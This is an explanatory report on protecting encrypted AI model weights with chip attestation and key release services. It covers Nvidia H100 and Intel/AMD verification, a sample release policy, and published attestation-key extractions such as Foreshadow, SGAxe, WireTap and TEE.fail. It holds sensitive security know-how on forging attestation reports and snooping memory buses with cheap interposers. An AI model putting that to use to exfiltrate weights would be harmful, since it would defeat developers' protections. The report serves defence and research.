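# How chip attestation and vendor signing keys can fail to protect hardware-locked model weights

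## How encrypted weights are tied to particular chips

Hardware-locked weights are encrypted AI model weights whose owner gives the decryption key only to chips that pass a check. The chips are AI accelerators, such as data-centre GPUs, and usually the server processors beside them. To pass, a chip must produce signed evidence of what it is and what software it has loaded, a procedure called attestation. The key holder, which controls the key and sets the conditions for releasing it, is normally the model's developer. Locking lets a developer run its model on other people's machines without giving them the model. It also shifts a good deal of trust to the chip vendor, because the evidence depends on the vendor's own signing keys. Those keys may therefore be a single point of failure for every model locked this way.

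### Weights, files and keys

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. The largest models have between a few hundred billion and a few trillion of them, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer. Weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's usage limits or monitoring, and can try to train it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains why these files are harder to guard than most secrets. Weights are of little use unless they are on machines that answer requests from the internet, whereas a certificate authority can keep its most important key permanently offline, split into pieces.

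Encrypting model weights means that only a small key has to be kept secret, rather than the whole file. A cipher such as AES-256 scrambles the files under a 32-byte key, and no known method can recover the contents in a useful time without it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a weight file format that uses this kind of encryption. Each tensor (one block of weights) has its own random key, and a master key encrypts all of those keys. The file's header stays readable so that existing software can still navigate the file, and it includes a signature to detect tampering and a policy stating who may have the master key. Encrypting a 32-billion-parameter model added only 178 KB to its size, but loading time in PyTorch, a common AI framework, rose from 1.6 seconds to 95. Decryption itself took only about a seventh of the time in the one tensor they profiled. A thief who copies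 the file can't read the weights without the master key. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy server for that key and leave its protection out of scope, so the key still has to be protected by other means.

A second difficulty is that a processor needs the unencrypted weights to multiply them by inputs. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted numbers, avoids this in principle, but it is slow. Zhu and colleagues cite several minutes for a single pass through a model of about 100 million parameters, and the largest models are thousands of times bigger. In practice the unencrypted weights have to exist somewhere, and whoever administers a machine can ordinarily read its memory. Naskar (2026) demonstrated this in *TESSERA* on a small Nvidia board whose processor and accelerator share memory. With administrator rights, and without exploiting any flaw, he recovered every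 byte of three small models while they were loaded.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret from the machine's operator. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory, blocks the operating system from reading it and switches off debugging tools inside the TEE. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run a whole virtual machine this way, called a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 GPU has an equivalent mode.

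### How a chip shows what it has loaded

A TEE protects weights only if it runs the right software. Attestation lets the key holder check this remotely. The process starts with firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads before anything else can use it. The manufacturer fixes the first code, the boot ROM, in silicon. Nothing checks the boot ROM, so it is part of the root of trust, the hardware, code and keys that everyone has to accept without proof. The boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware and verifies that it carries a signature from the vendor's firmware signing key before letting it run. Each later stage checks the next one in the same way.

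Along the way, the chip measures code and configuration by computing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if one bit of the input changes. The chip gathers these measurements into an attestation report and signs it with its attestation key. The recipient compares the measurements with the reference values that the vendor publishes as correct. Reference values for the application software have to come from whoever built and reviewed it.

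The signature is useful only if the recipient knows whose key made it, which certificates establish. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. During manufacture, each chip receives its own private key, called the device identity key, and the vendor signs a certificate for the matching public key. The device identity key then certifies the attestation key, though in some products the vendor certifies the attestation key directly. Starting from a report, a verifier can follow this certificate chain up to the vendor's root key, whose public half it already has. The chain can be trusted only if its private keys stay secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this secrecy as a guarantee that the hardware provider has to give, since the customer cannot check it.

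A report usually covers only what the chip measured at launch, not anything that started later. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, an engineering post from Confidential AI, a vendor of such systems, describes two groups of containers on one server that produced identical attestations while running different programs. The company had to build a separate identity for each workload before it could release keys based on which workload was asking.

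### One key release, from request to decryption

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a customer to run on the customer's own servers, as in Confidential AI's example. The steps below combine its account with the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted files. The key goes to a key release service, a server that checks a chip's evidence and then sends it the key, together with a policy naming the acceptable hardware and software.
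2. The customer starts a confidential virtual machine that contains a small loader program. The loader can be public, because it holds no secret yet. The chip measures it at launch.
3. Inside the TEE, the loader generates a new key pair and contacts the service. The traffic passes through the customer's ordinary software, which can cut it off but cannot read it.
4. The loader obtains an attestation report with its new public key inside. Usually the report also includes a random number that the service has just sent, so that nobody can present an old report a second time.
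5. The service verifies the signature and the certificate chain, compares the measurements with the reference values and applies the policy.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key to the public key in the report and sends it back. Only the loader can open it, since the private half has never left the TEE.
7. The loader decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the accelerator.

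How the weights reach the accelerator depends on whether it has a trusted execution environment (TEE) of its own. If it does, the processor and accelerator set up an encrypted channel that protects the weights in transit, but the key holder has to check both chips. If it doesn't, the weights leave the processor unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement "is not airtight".

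Security also depends on where the service that releases the decryption key runs. The cloud provider's own key management system is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and grant themselves decryption rights without attacking a chip. Running the service on the developer's own server prevents this, but the developer must then write the code that checks attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to run the service inside a TEE, so that the key never exists outside one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights as requiring this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves.

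### Encrypting the key to one chip in advance

The other design doesn't need the service. In Naskar's version, the device maker creates a key pair for each chip, burns the private key into fuses that only a protected part of the chip can read, and certifies the public key. The developer uses that public key to encrypt the model's key along with a fingerprint of the approved application's code-signing certificate. The customer receives this encrypted package with the weights. When the application starts, the chip decrypts the package internally, checks the fingerprint against the program requesting the key, and loads the key into a decryption engine between memory and the accelerator. Naskar has not built the chip, and his figure of 98.4% of normal memory bandwidth is a projection from measurements on existing processors.

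Encrypting in advance suits phones, vehicles and other equipment that cannot count on a network, and it leaves no server to attack. However, the key holder cannot later withdraw approval of a chip. A release service can stop accepting a chip, for example after someone publishes a flaw in its firmware. A package encrypted in advance reflects only what the developer knew on the day of encryption, and nothing in Naskar's package ties it to a firmware version. Neither design can take back a key that has already got out. The designs also differ in what a thief gains by extracting the chip's long-lived secret. In the service design, the secret only signs, so the thief can impersonate the chip from then on, until the service stops accepting it. In the advance design, the secret decrypts, so the thief can open every package that anyone has ever made for that chip.

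### Three adversaries

The weakest of the three attackers is a thief who has the stolen encrypted files and his own machines. With a release service, he has to get an attestation report accepted. He could extract the attestation key from any genuine chip the policy allows and use it to sign false reports on an unprotected machine. He could also bypass attestation by attacking the service or its administrator account. If the policy accepts every genuine chip of a certain type, he can buy one, but he must still run the approved software on it and break the protection from inside. A policy that lists individual chips prevents this. So does advance encryption, because he then needs the private key of one particular chip in someone else's building.

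A host that lawfully holds approved chips starts much closer to the weights, because the key is meant to be delivered to its premises. The host controls the operating system, the network, the power supply and the circuit board, and the standard threat model for confidential computing assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. The host must still get the key or the plain weights out of the TEE, run altered software while the report shows the approved measurements, or extract the attestation key and use it to answer the service from an unprotected machine. If the package was encrypted in advance, the host can work on the chip offline for as long as it likes, without sending requests that someone might notice. NVIDIA names theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for a model provider. Yet the chip vendors exclude many physical attacks from what they promise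 to resist, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) leaves the physical security of the data centre to its compute providers for now, which doesn't help a developer worried about the provider itself.

The third is a state that can give orders to the chip vendor. It can obtain the weights without defeating the hardware if it has the encrypted files, which it can steal or lawfully host, and a vendor signature. The signature could be on a certificate for a fake "chip" whose private key the state holds, or on firmware that leaks the data it processes. If the maker generated the device keys outside the chip and kept copies, the state could use those copies instead of a signature. Under either design, the key holder's checks would succeed because the signatures are real. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted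 suppliers among the severe security challenges for any scheme that relies on features inside AI chips. It proposes openly vetted designs for those features and ways to compare a finished chip with its published design, but presents both as research still to be done.

### Who proposes locking, and who does it

In a May 2024 post, an early public call for the idea from a leading developer, OpenAI asked for GPUs that can prove their authenticity and for weights that only authorised parties' GPUs can decrypt. It called the technology nascent, with success "far from given". OpenAI has published less detail since. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, its next account of its security covered staff identity, access control and credential storage. In May 2025 OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security" for deployments in other countries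 but gave no design. It has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its trusted computing requirements, which suggests work in progress.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend keeping weights encrypted even in use, to defend against attackers and insiders who get past ordinary access controls. They expect this to be easier for inference (running a finished model) than for training, where it requires larger changes to infrastructure and makes debugging harder. Anthropic described a similar loader two months later and said that it was "still early in this work". Baker and colleagues want to use the same chip features to let states check that a rival is keeping an agreement on AI development. They think on-chip checks could probably be circumvented until the research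 advances.

The hardware has advanced faster than developers have adopted it. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described most confidential computing as confined to ordinary processors. By June, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) had announced general availability of H100 support in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for joint work on secret data, and a preview of confidential machines with Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia claims that inference under confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed.

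It is harder to document cases where valuable weights have actually been locked. Google's Gemini is the clearest. In April 2025 NVIDIA and Google announced that the models would run on Blackwell systems in customers' own data centres, with confidential computing protecting both the model's owner and the user. CIO Dive later reported that Google had opened the on-premises service to enterprise customers. This puts a leading developer's weights in buildings run by the second kind of adversary. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists Dell with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and the speech company Deepgram. These are suppliers' accounts, and *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still ranked confidential computing for key AI components fourth in importance among the measures the field has yet to put in place.

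Lugani and Narjala also announced that Intel can now verify a Confidential Space machine independently of Google before any key is released. The customer no longer has to rely on Google's assurances about its own computers, but does rely on Intel's verification, which uses evidence from Intel's own hardware.

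## What a key holder checks before releasing a key to an accelerator

Intel's verification covers only the processor. The accelerator has its own keys and certificates, usually from a different vendor, and the key holder has to check those too. The best documented case is the H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia publishes only overviews of how the H100 starts up and proves its identity, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They intercepted the messages between Nvidia's driver and the GPU and compared them with Nvidia's patents. Some of the steps they describe are therefore inferred.

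### Signed firmware at start-up

Besides the units that do the arithmetic, an H100 contains several small control processors, which start one after another. Some boards also have an external security chip, made by Microchip, that starts before any of them. The Foundation Security Processor is the first of the control processors to start. Its boot ROM checks the signature on its first firmware, and so does the Microchip chip on boards that have one. Nvidia's driver, which runs on the server's processor, then sends the GPU two more signed images. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the first image, and that image verifies the second before launching it on the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The Secure Processor, which Nvidia built for confidential mode, starts last.

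The key holder observes none of this. It trusts the boot ROM to reject unsigned code, and it trusts Nvidia not to sign harmful code. A valid signature also doesn't show that the firmware is current, because Nvidia's signature on an old version stays valid.

### The certificate chain and revocation

An H100's device identity key is stored in fuses, and the patents that Gu and colleagues studied indicate that only the Secure Processor can read it. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a chip running altered firmware cannot recreate the attestation key for the approved version. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists every result its verification software returns, includes a check that the firmware identifier in the attestation key's certificate matches the attestation report.

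The chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the other three, which are for Nvidia's provisioning authority, the chip model and the root. A compromised driver could supply a false root and a chain that matches it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own stored copy.

A valid certificate chain shows that a chip certified by Nvidia signed the report, provided the chip has kept its identity key secret and Nvidia's certificate authority has certified only genuine chips. It doesn't show where the chip is, so an attacker can relay a real report from a GPU in another machine.

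A genuine certificate may belong to a chip whose key has leaked, so the verifier checks each certificate with Nvidia's revocation service. The service uses OCSP, a standard protocol that returns a status of good, revoked or unknown. The verifier includes a random number in its query and checks that the signed reply contains it, so that nobody can replay an answer from before the revocation. *EnclaveX* (2026), a separate design for confidential AI on the same GPUs, uses the same queries. Nvidia can also place a certificate on hold. Its software then returns a warning, and the key holder needs a rule for handling it. The key holder trusts Nvidia to discover leaked keys and act on them, because a stolen key's certificate stays good if nobody notices the theft.

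### The 64 measurement records

The verifier next checks the signature on the attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one piece of firmware or configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier uses those version numbers to download two files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, and the verifier again completes the chain with a root certificate that it already holds. It then builds a list of allowed values from both files, compares the report with it, and fails the GPU if there is any mismatch.

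At this step the key holder trusts the chip to hash what it actually loaded, and trusts Nvidia's reference-value service to publish the right hashes. A match doesn't show that the firmware is recent. The version numbers in the report determine which reference files the verifier downloads, so old firmware can pass against its own old values for as long as Nvidia publishes them and leaves their certificates unrevoked. A sample listing on a wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, includes reference values for driver 535.104.05, while the driver in Nvidia's August 2025 release was 580.65.06. A key holder who wants recent firmware has to set its own minimum versions.

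### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

The "driver" reference values don't cover all of the driver. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that GPU attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver, the part that runs inside the operating system and controls the GPU. According to a reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

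The kernel driver holds the keys that protect weights on their way to the GPU. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it and the driver agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. A host that could substitute its own driver would have those keys, and could also read the weights in ordinary memory before they reached the GPU.

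The confidential virtual machine closes this gap by shielding the driver as well as the weights. Its own attestation report can cover the driver if the measured software image includes it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that confidential mode requires a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and recommends the newer SEV-SNP version of AMD's technology to protect memory integrity. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, uses the processor as its trust anchor.

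So the key holder has to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine has in effect compromised the GPU's protection too. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from server processors. The key holder also has to know which software image it is approving, because a validly signed CPU report doesn't help if the key holder has never examined the image behind the measurement.

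### What outsiders cannot inspect

A key holder can use reference values to confirm that Nvidia published the firmware, but not that the firmware is sound. Outsiders can do little to check that, because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which control processor produces the attestation report. It was identified as the Foundation Security Processor in a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's conference, but as the Secure Processor in the patents. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but it shows how little Nvidia has documented.

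Gu and colleagues had the same trouble with the GPU's control registers, which host software normally uses to read and change the GPU's settings. Confidential mode turns on a filter meant to block most of this access. They tested it with a program that read the whole 16 MB register space in both modes, about 4.2 million reads each time. In normal mode, roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value. In confidential mode only 1,042 did, while 99.78% returned zero and the rest returned errors. The filter clearly works, but Nvidia has not documented what the 1,042 remaining registers contain or why the host needs them. They may hold nothing more sensitive than temperature readings, but Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain them.

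The team identified six routes for data between processor and GPU and looked for leaks on each. On the routes they could observe, the bulk contents were encrypted, but some surrounding information was exposed, such as the state of command queues and the time that large transfers took. They reported this to Nvidia. Weights travel by the sixth route, through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. The relevant parts of CUDA are also proprietary, so the team marked the security of that route as unknown and could only reason about how it ought to work.

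### Genuine chips that fail

A strict comparison also rejects some genuine GPUs. NVIDIA repairs some faulty Hopper GPUs, instead of replacing them, by programming fuses that permanently switch off a bad memory channel. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. Drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch. In its advisory, NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, attributes the failures to a known hardware change rather than a vulnerability, and recommends updating the driver.

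It also suggests that customers refer to the advisory when they explain the failure to their security teams. That is reasonable inside one company, but a key holder dealing with someone else's data centre should be more careful, since a host that had tampered with a GPU could offer the same explanation. The key holder can refuse to release the key until the GPU passes, which a repaired GPU will do once the host updates the driver. The kernel driver is part of the virtual machine's image, so the update changes the CPU-side measurement, and the key holder must plan to approve the new image before releasing anything to it.

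A GPU that is running programs has not necessarily passed any check. Normally, a GPU in confidential mode accepts no work until the user or the attestation software sets a flag marking it as ready. In developer-tools mode, according to NVIDIA (2025), the flag is already set, although attestation will fail. This mode keeps the encryption on but reopens the performance counters, from which an observer might infer what the GPU is doing.

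### Several GPUs, and whole racks

The discussion so far has assumed one GPU, but a large model needs several. At one byte per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model needs 400 GB, five times the memory of each H100 that Gu and colleagues tested. Hopper GPUs have a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation in this mode also measures the switches. Traffic to the processor stays encrypted, but traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, is left unencrypted for performance. Someone who could tap those links inside the server could read what the GPUs send one another, which weakens the protection for a key holder whose main worry is the host.

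Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink in hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it also encrypts the GPU's memory, although that team could not test Blackwell because no cloud provider yet offered it in confidential mode. Software support came later than the chips. NVIDIA's August 2025 release still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, were running models across eight. They found that inference ran about 1–3% slower when they configured the software well and 30–40% slower when they didn't. They work for Confidential AI, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, and they assumed the security features work.

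Blackwell's design also allows the GPU to read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, using a method called Trusted I/O. At present, the two exchange software-encrypted data through a shared buffer. With Trusted I/O, a security module on the processor's side verifies the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision before the GPU gets access. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's 590 driver did not yet support Trusted I/O and that the first pieces reached Linux in February 2026.

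Nvidia calls the main system in Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. It joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia lists it as in full production. The CPUs are Nvidia's own Vera chips, which support confidential computing, unlike their predecessor, Grace. With an H100, Intel or AMD supplies the evidence about the virtual machine, so anyone misusing Nvidia's keys would still have to get past that check. In a Vera Rubin rack, the key holder relies on Nvidia for evidence about both the GPUs and the virtual machine.

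In a conference talk in June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, said that attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge. They also named gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and the problem of binding separate components together so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a part. In a rack of 72 GPUs, one substituted GPU could receive a share of the weights. Anyone planning to release a key to such a rack should ask Nvidia whether a single report covers the whole rack, and what prevents one tray from attesting in place of another.

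### Nvidia's verifier or the key holder's own

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service can do the checking for the key holder. It receives the GPU's evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed token with the result. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service explains that it runs in an attested enclave and that Nvidia collects IP addresses and the identity of each GPU. Nvidia could therefore learn which chips are requesting keys, and when. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the service also checks the processor's evidence. Intel describes a different arrangement, in which its own service verifies the virtual machine and Nvidia's verifies the GPU.

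The key holder can instead run the comparison locally. This reduces its dependence on Nvidia without ending it, because a local verifier still uses Nvidia's reference-value and revocation services. The key holder can keep its own copies of the reference values, since they are public and signed, and Nvidia's programming interface accepts a store of them as an input. Keeping copies also lets it notice if Nvidia later publishes something different for the same version. Archived copies don't work for revocation answers, which have to be fresh.

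NVIDIA labels its hosted service "Most Secure", which may be true for a customer who would otherwise write a poor verifier. For the owner of valuable weights, the service adds one more NVIDIA key to trust, the one that signs the tokens. Anyone who controlled that key could approve a machine with no GPU. A key holder with enough staff should verify the raw report itself. It could also query the hosted service and refuse to release the key whenever the two results disagree. This would catch both forged tokens and bugs in its own verifier, but NVIDIA would see the request.

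In the flow that Gu and colleagues traced, the local verifier runs inside the virtual machine. This suits a user checking that the GPU attached to their own machine is genuine, but a remote weight owner would learn the result only from software on the customer's premises. The raw evidence should go to the key release service instead. If it doesn't, the verifier has to be part of the image that the key holder has examined and approved. Ready-made release services don't always verify the evidence themselves. Nvidia's instructions for Trustee, an open-source release service, configure it to pass GPU evidence to Nvidia's hosted verifier.

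### A release policy in order

The policy below assumes that the key holder runs its own verifier and refuses to release the key if any step fails. Someone reviewing a past release can repeat these steps with the stored evidence.

1. Generate a new random number for the request. Reject any processor or GPU report that does not contain it or a value derived from it.
2. Verify the confidential virtual machine's report against Intel's or AMD's certificates, including their revocation status. Accept only a measurement of an image that you have built or examined, with Nvidia's kernel driver inside it.
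3. Confirm that the report contains the public key to which you will encrypt the weights' key.
4. Verify the GPU's certificate chain up to your own stored copy of Nvidia's root certificate. Check that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the GPU's report.
5. Ask for the revocation status of every certificate, including those behind the reference values. Accept only a fresh, signed "good". Count "unknown", "on hold" and no reply as refusals, and decide before an outage, not during one, who may make an exception.
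6. Verify the signature on the GPU's report. Require confidential mode, with secure boot on and debugging off, and the GPU model that you expect.
7. Compare the driver and VBIOS versions with your own minimum list before looking at any reference values.
8. Verify the signatures on the reference values and compare all the measurements with them. If the host blames a repaired memory channel, ask for the newer driver and run the checks again.
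9. Look up the GPU's unique identity in a list of the chips that this customer has told you about.
10. For a group of GPUs, repeat steps 4 to 9 for each one, make the equivalent checks on each switch, and confirm that the number of devices is right. On Hopper, release only if you accept unencrypted traffic between the GPUs.
11. Release the key, and store the raw reports, the revocation answers, the reference values and the version of the policy that you applied.
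12. Set a date for the next attestation. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, yet its release notes recommend doing it regularly. A later failure can still stop you from sending that machine the next model.

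## How attestation keys have been extracted from chips

Most steps of that policy assume that a chip's private keys have never left it. Researchers have extracted such keys several times, and the four cases below all concern Intel processors. These cases matter to anyone releasing weights to a GPU, because only the processor's report covers the loader and the driver.

### Why one key can vouch for any computer

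A verifier never examines the chip itself, so its conclusions about the hardware depend entirely on the signature on the report. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide to running TDX servers, checking the signature against Intel's certificates guarantees that a genuine Intel CPU produced the report. This guarantee holds only while the CPU has the only copy of the signing key.

A thief who has copied one attestation key can use it to get the key to some weights from a key release service, without running the approved software or breaking into it. He generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop, then writes a report containing his public key, the service's random number and the measurements of the approved software, which are not secret. He signs the report with the stolen key. The signature is valid, the certificates are genuine and the measurements match, so the service encrypts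 the weights' key with the thief's public key. He can then decrypt it with the private key on his laptop.

An attacker with a leaked attestation key can run protected programs outside any TEE. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues built an emulator that does this on AMD, ARM and Apple processors, which they describe in *SGX.Fail*, a survey of attacks on an older Intel TEE. Every report the emulator produces is signed as if it came from a genuine Intel chip.

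### Foreshadow (2018)

That older TEE is Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel writes and signs the Quoting Enclave, the program that signs attestation reports. Between uses, the operating system stores the attestation key on disk, encrypted under a "sealing key" that only Intel's enclaves on that processor can derive. Anyone who can read the Quoting Enclave's memory at the right moment can take the sealing key and decrypt the attestation key.

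In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted attestation keys without needing any mistake in the enclave's code. Processors save time by running instructions before they finish checking whether the program may access the data. When the check fails, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, and an attacker can recover the data by timing later memory accesses. On the affected chips, a certain kind of failed check still let the processor compute with data in its innermost cache, including an enclave's secrets.

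*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needed only software. An ordinary program on the same machine, which in a shared cloud might be another customer's, could carry out the basic version. An attacker who also controlled the operating system could read a whole enclave, even one that wasn't running. The team signed false reports with the extracted attestation key, and Intel's attestation service approved them.

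Patches available at the time, including those for a related flaw called Meltdown, could not have prevented this attack. The researchers reported the flaw to Intel in January 2018 and published in August. Fixing it required new microcode (the updatable instructions inside the processor) and changes to operating systems and the software that runs virtual machines. A machine's owner would probably not notice an attack, because it leaves no trace in typical log files and an attacker with administrator rights can edit the logs.

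The repair also protects only verifiers that refuse unpatched machines. *SGX.Fail* found that PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player program, still accepted unpatched PCs four years later, so an attacker could use Foreshadow to steal a key from one and present it to PowerDVD.

### SGAxe (2020)

By 2020 Intel had dealt with several leaks of this type, partly with microcode that overwrites the processor's internal buffers when it switches between programs. An attack called CacheOut got around this because data pushed out of the processor's cache could land in one of those buffers after the overwriting, where an attacker could sample it. In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin used CacheOut on the Quoting Enclave.

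The attackers needed control of the operating system, which SGX is designed to withstand. They also turned on a processor feature that operating systems normally leave off. The machine was a desktop PC with an Intel Core i9-9900K, running the latest microcode and the version of the Quoting Enclave that Intel had just hardened against another attack. Intel's attestation service gave it the highest rating, TRUSTED. A verifier that followed Intel's advice exactly would have accepted this machine, and later the attestations forged with its key.

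Over five runs, the team recovered on average 84% of the bytes they wanted, without knowing which ones were wrong. Those bytes were an expanded form of the sealing key, in which each part can be calculated from others. The team used this redundancy to find the errors and reconstruct the key within seconds on a laptop. Code inside the enclave could not have prevented the attack, which reads the enclave's memory while the enclave is paused.

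The team told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019, and Intel said it would release microcode on 9 June 2020 to stop the leak.

### From group signatures to one key per machine

Both attacks extracted attestation keys whose theft was unusually hard to contain. At the time, SGX signed its reports with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme. A group signature shows that some member of a group signed but not which one, and Intel's groups contained millions of processors. This protected the privacy of people whose PCs had to attest to online services, but it also hid thieves. In the fully anonymous mode, a verifier could not tell which machine had signed, so a thief could use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of fake machines until Intel found out and revoked it.

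EPID also had a linkable mode, Intel's recommended default, that let a service recognise when a report came from a different machine than before. Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin considered this fortunate, because the anonymous mode would have cast doubt on every machine in the group.

Each attestation took more work as more machines in the group were revoked. *SGX.Fail* calculated that an attacker could make each attestation in a group take about an hour by extracting and publishing the keys of about 720,000 of its machines, at an estimated cost of $36 million, or $50 a machine.

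Intel moved to a different scheme, DCAP, for data centres. Each machine has its own key and certificate, and every report includes an identifier for the processor that produced it. A key holder can compare that identifier with a list of expected machines, and Intel can revoke one machine without affecting the others.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that a leaked DCAP key compromises only one processor's identity, but that a verifier still cannot know whether a thief produced a given report. How much damage the thief can do depends on the key holder's policy. One stolen key is enough to pass a policy that accepts every genuine Intel machine, and the thief can do this from anywhere, but if the policy names particular machines, the thief needs the key of one of those.

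### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Microcode could stop the Foreshadow and CacheOut leaks because the fault was in how the processor handled data internally. The two 2025 extractions exploit a memory encryption design that Intel built into the hardware.

SGX on PCs encrypted an enclave's memory and checked that nobody had altered it or replaced it with an older copy. In their 2019 article, Van Bulck and colleagues could still describe enclaves as resistant to probes on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. But this protection covered at most 512 MB. To cover up to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to a simpler form of encryption called AES-XTS.

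AES-XTS as Intel uses it is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the bus cannot decrypt the data but can see when a value recurs at the same address. If there are only a few possible values, the observer can get the processor to write each of them and build a dictionary of the ciphertexts. A 16-byte block of model weights generally has far too many possible values for this, so the method doesn't expose the weights directly. But some calculations with secret keys repeatedly fetch entries from a small table, and the order of the fetches reveals the key.

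### WireTap (2025)

On 30 September 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which applies this idea to SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel identifies these servers as its third-generation Xeon machines. The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module and recorded the traffic without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack requires physical access to the server and that anyone could build the interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand electronics. The researchers extracted the machine's attestation key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

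*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the team used the key to forge reports that Intel's verification library accepted. They tested the forged reports against four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. On the test version of one, Secret Network, a forged report was enough to join as a trusted node and receive the seed from which the network derives its encryption keys. This process is very close to what a key release service does. The WireTap researchers advised such networks to require some further permission before accepting newcomers as trusted nodes.

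A separate group published the Battering RAM attack at about the same time. Its interposer redirects memory addresses, which lets the attacker change protected memory as well as read it. Intel says that newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that adds protection against redirection. Intel doesn't offer that mode as a defence against an interposer that only reads memory traffic.

### TEE.fail (2025)

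Four weeks later, on 28 October, much of the WireTap team published *TEE.fail*, which extended the attack to DDR5 memory and so to Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the technologies that protect weights on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues wanted to learn what a physical attack costs. Earlier research had put the equipment at about $170,000, and companies selling TEE-based services often argued that such attacks required specialised laboratories. The team built their interposer for under $1,000 with a simple soldering iron and tweezers, and recorded the traffic with logic analysers that were cheap because they were obsolete. The Ritual engineer says extracting a key takes about 15 minutes.

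Intel requires at least eight memory modules before a server will activate TDX, but the team's equipment could monitor only one channel. The attack assumes control of the operating system, so the team could route the sensitive data through that channel and slow the enclave down to match the recording.

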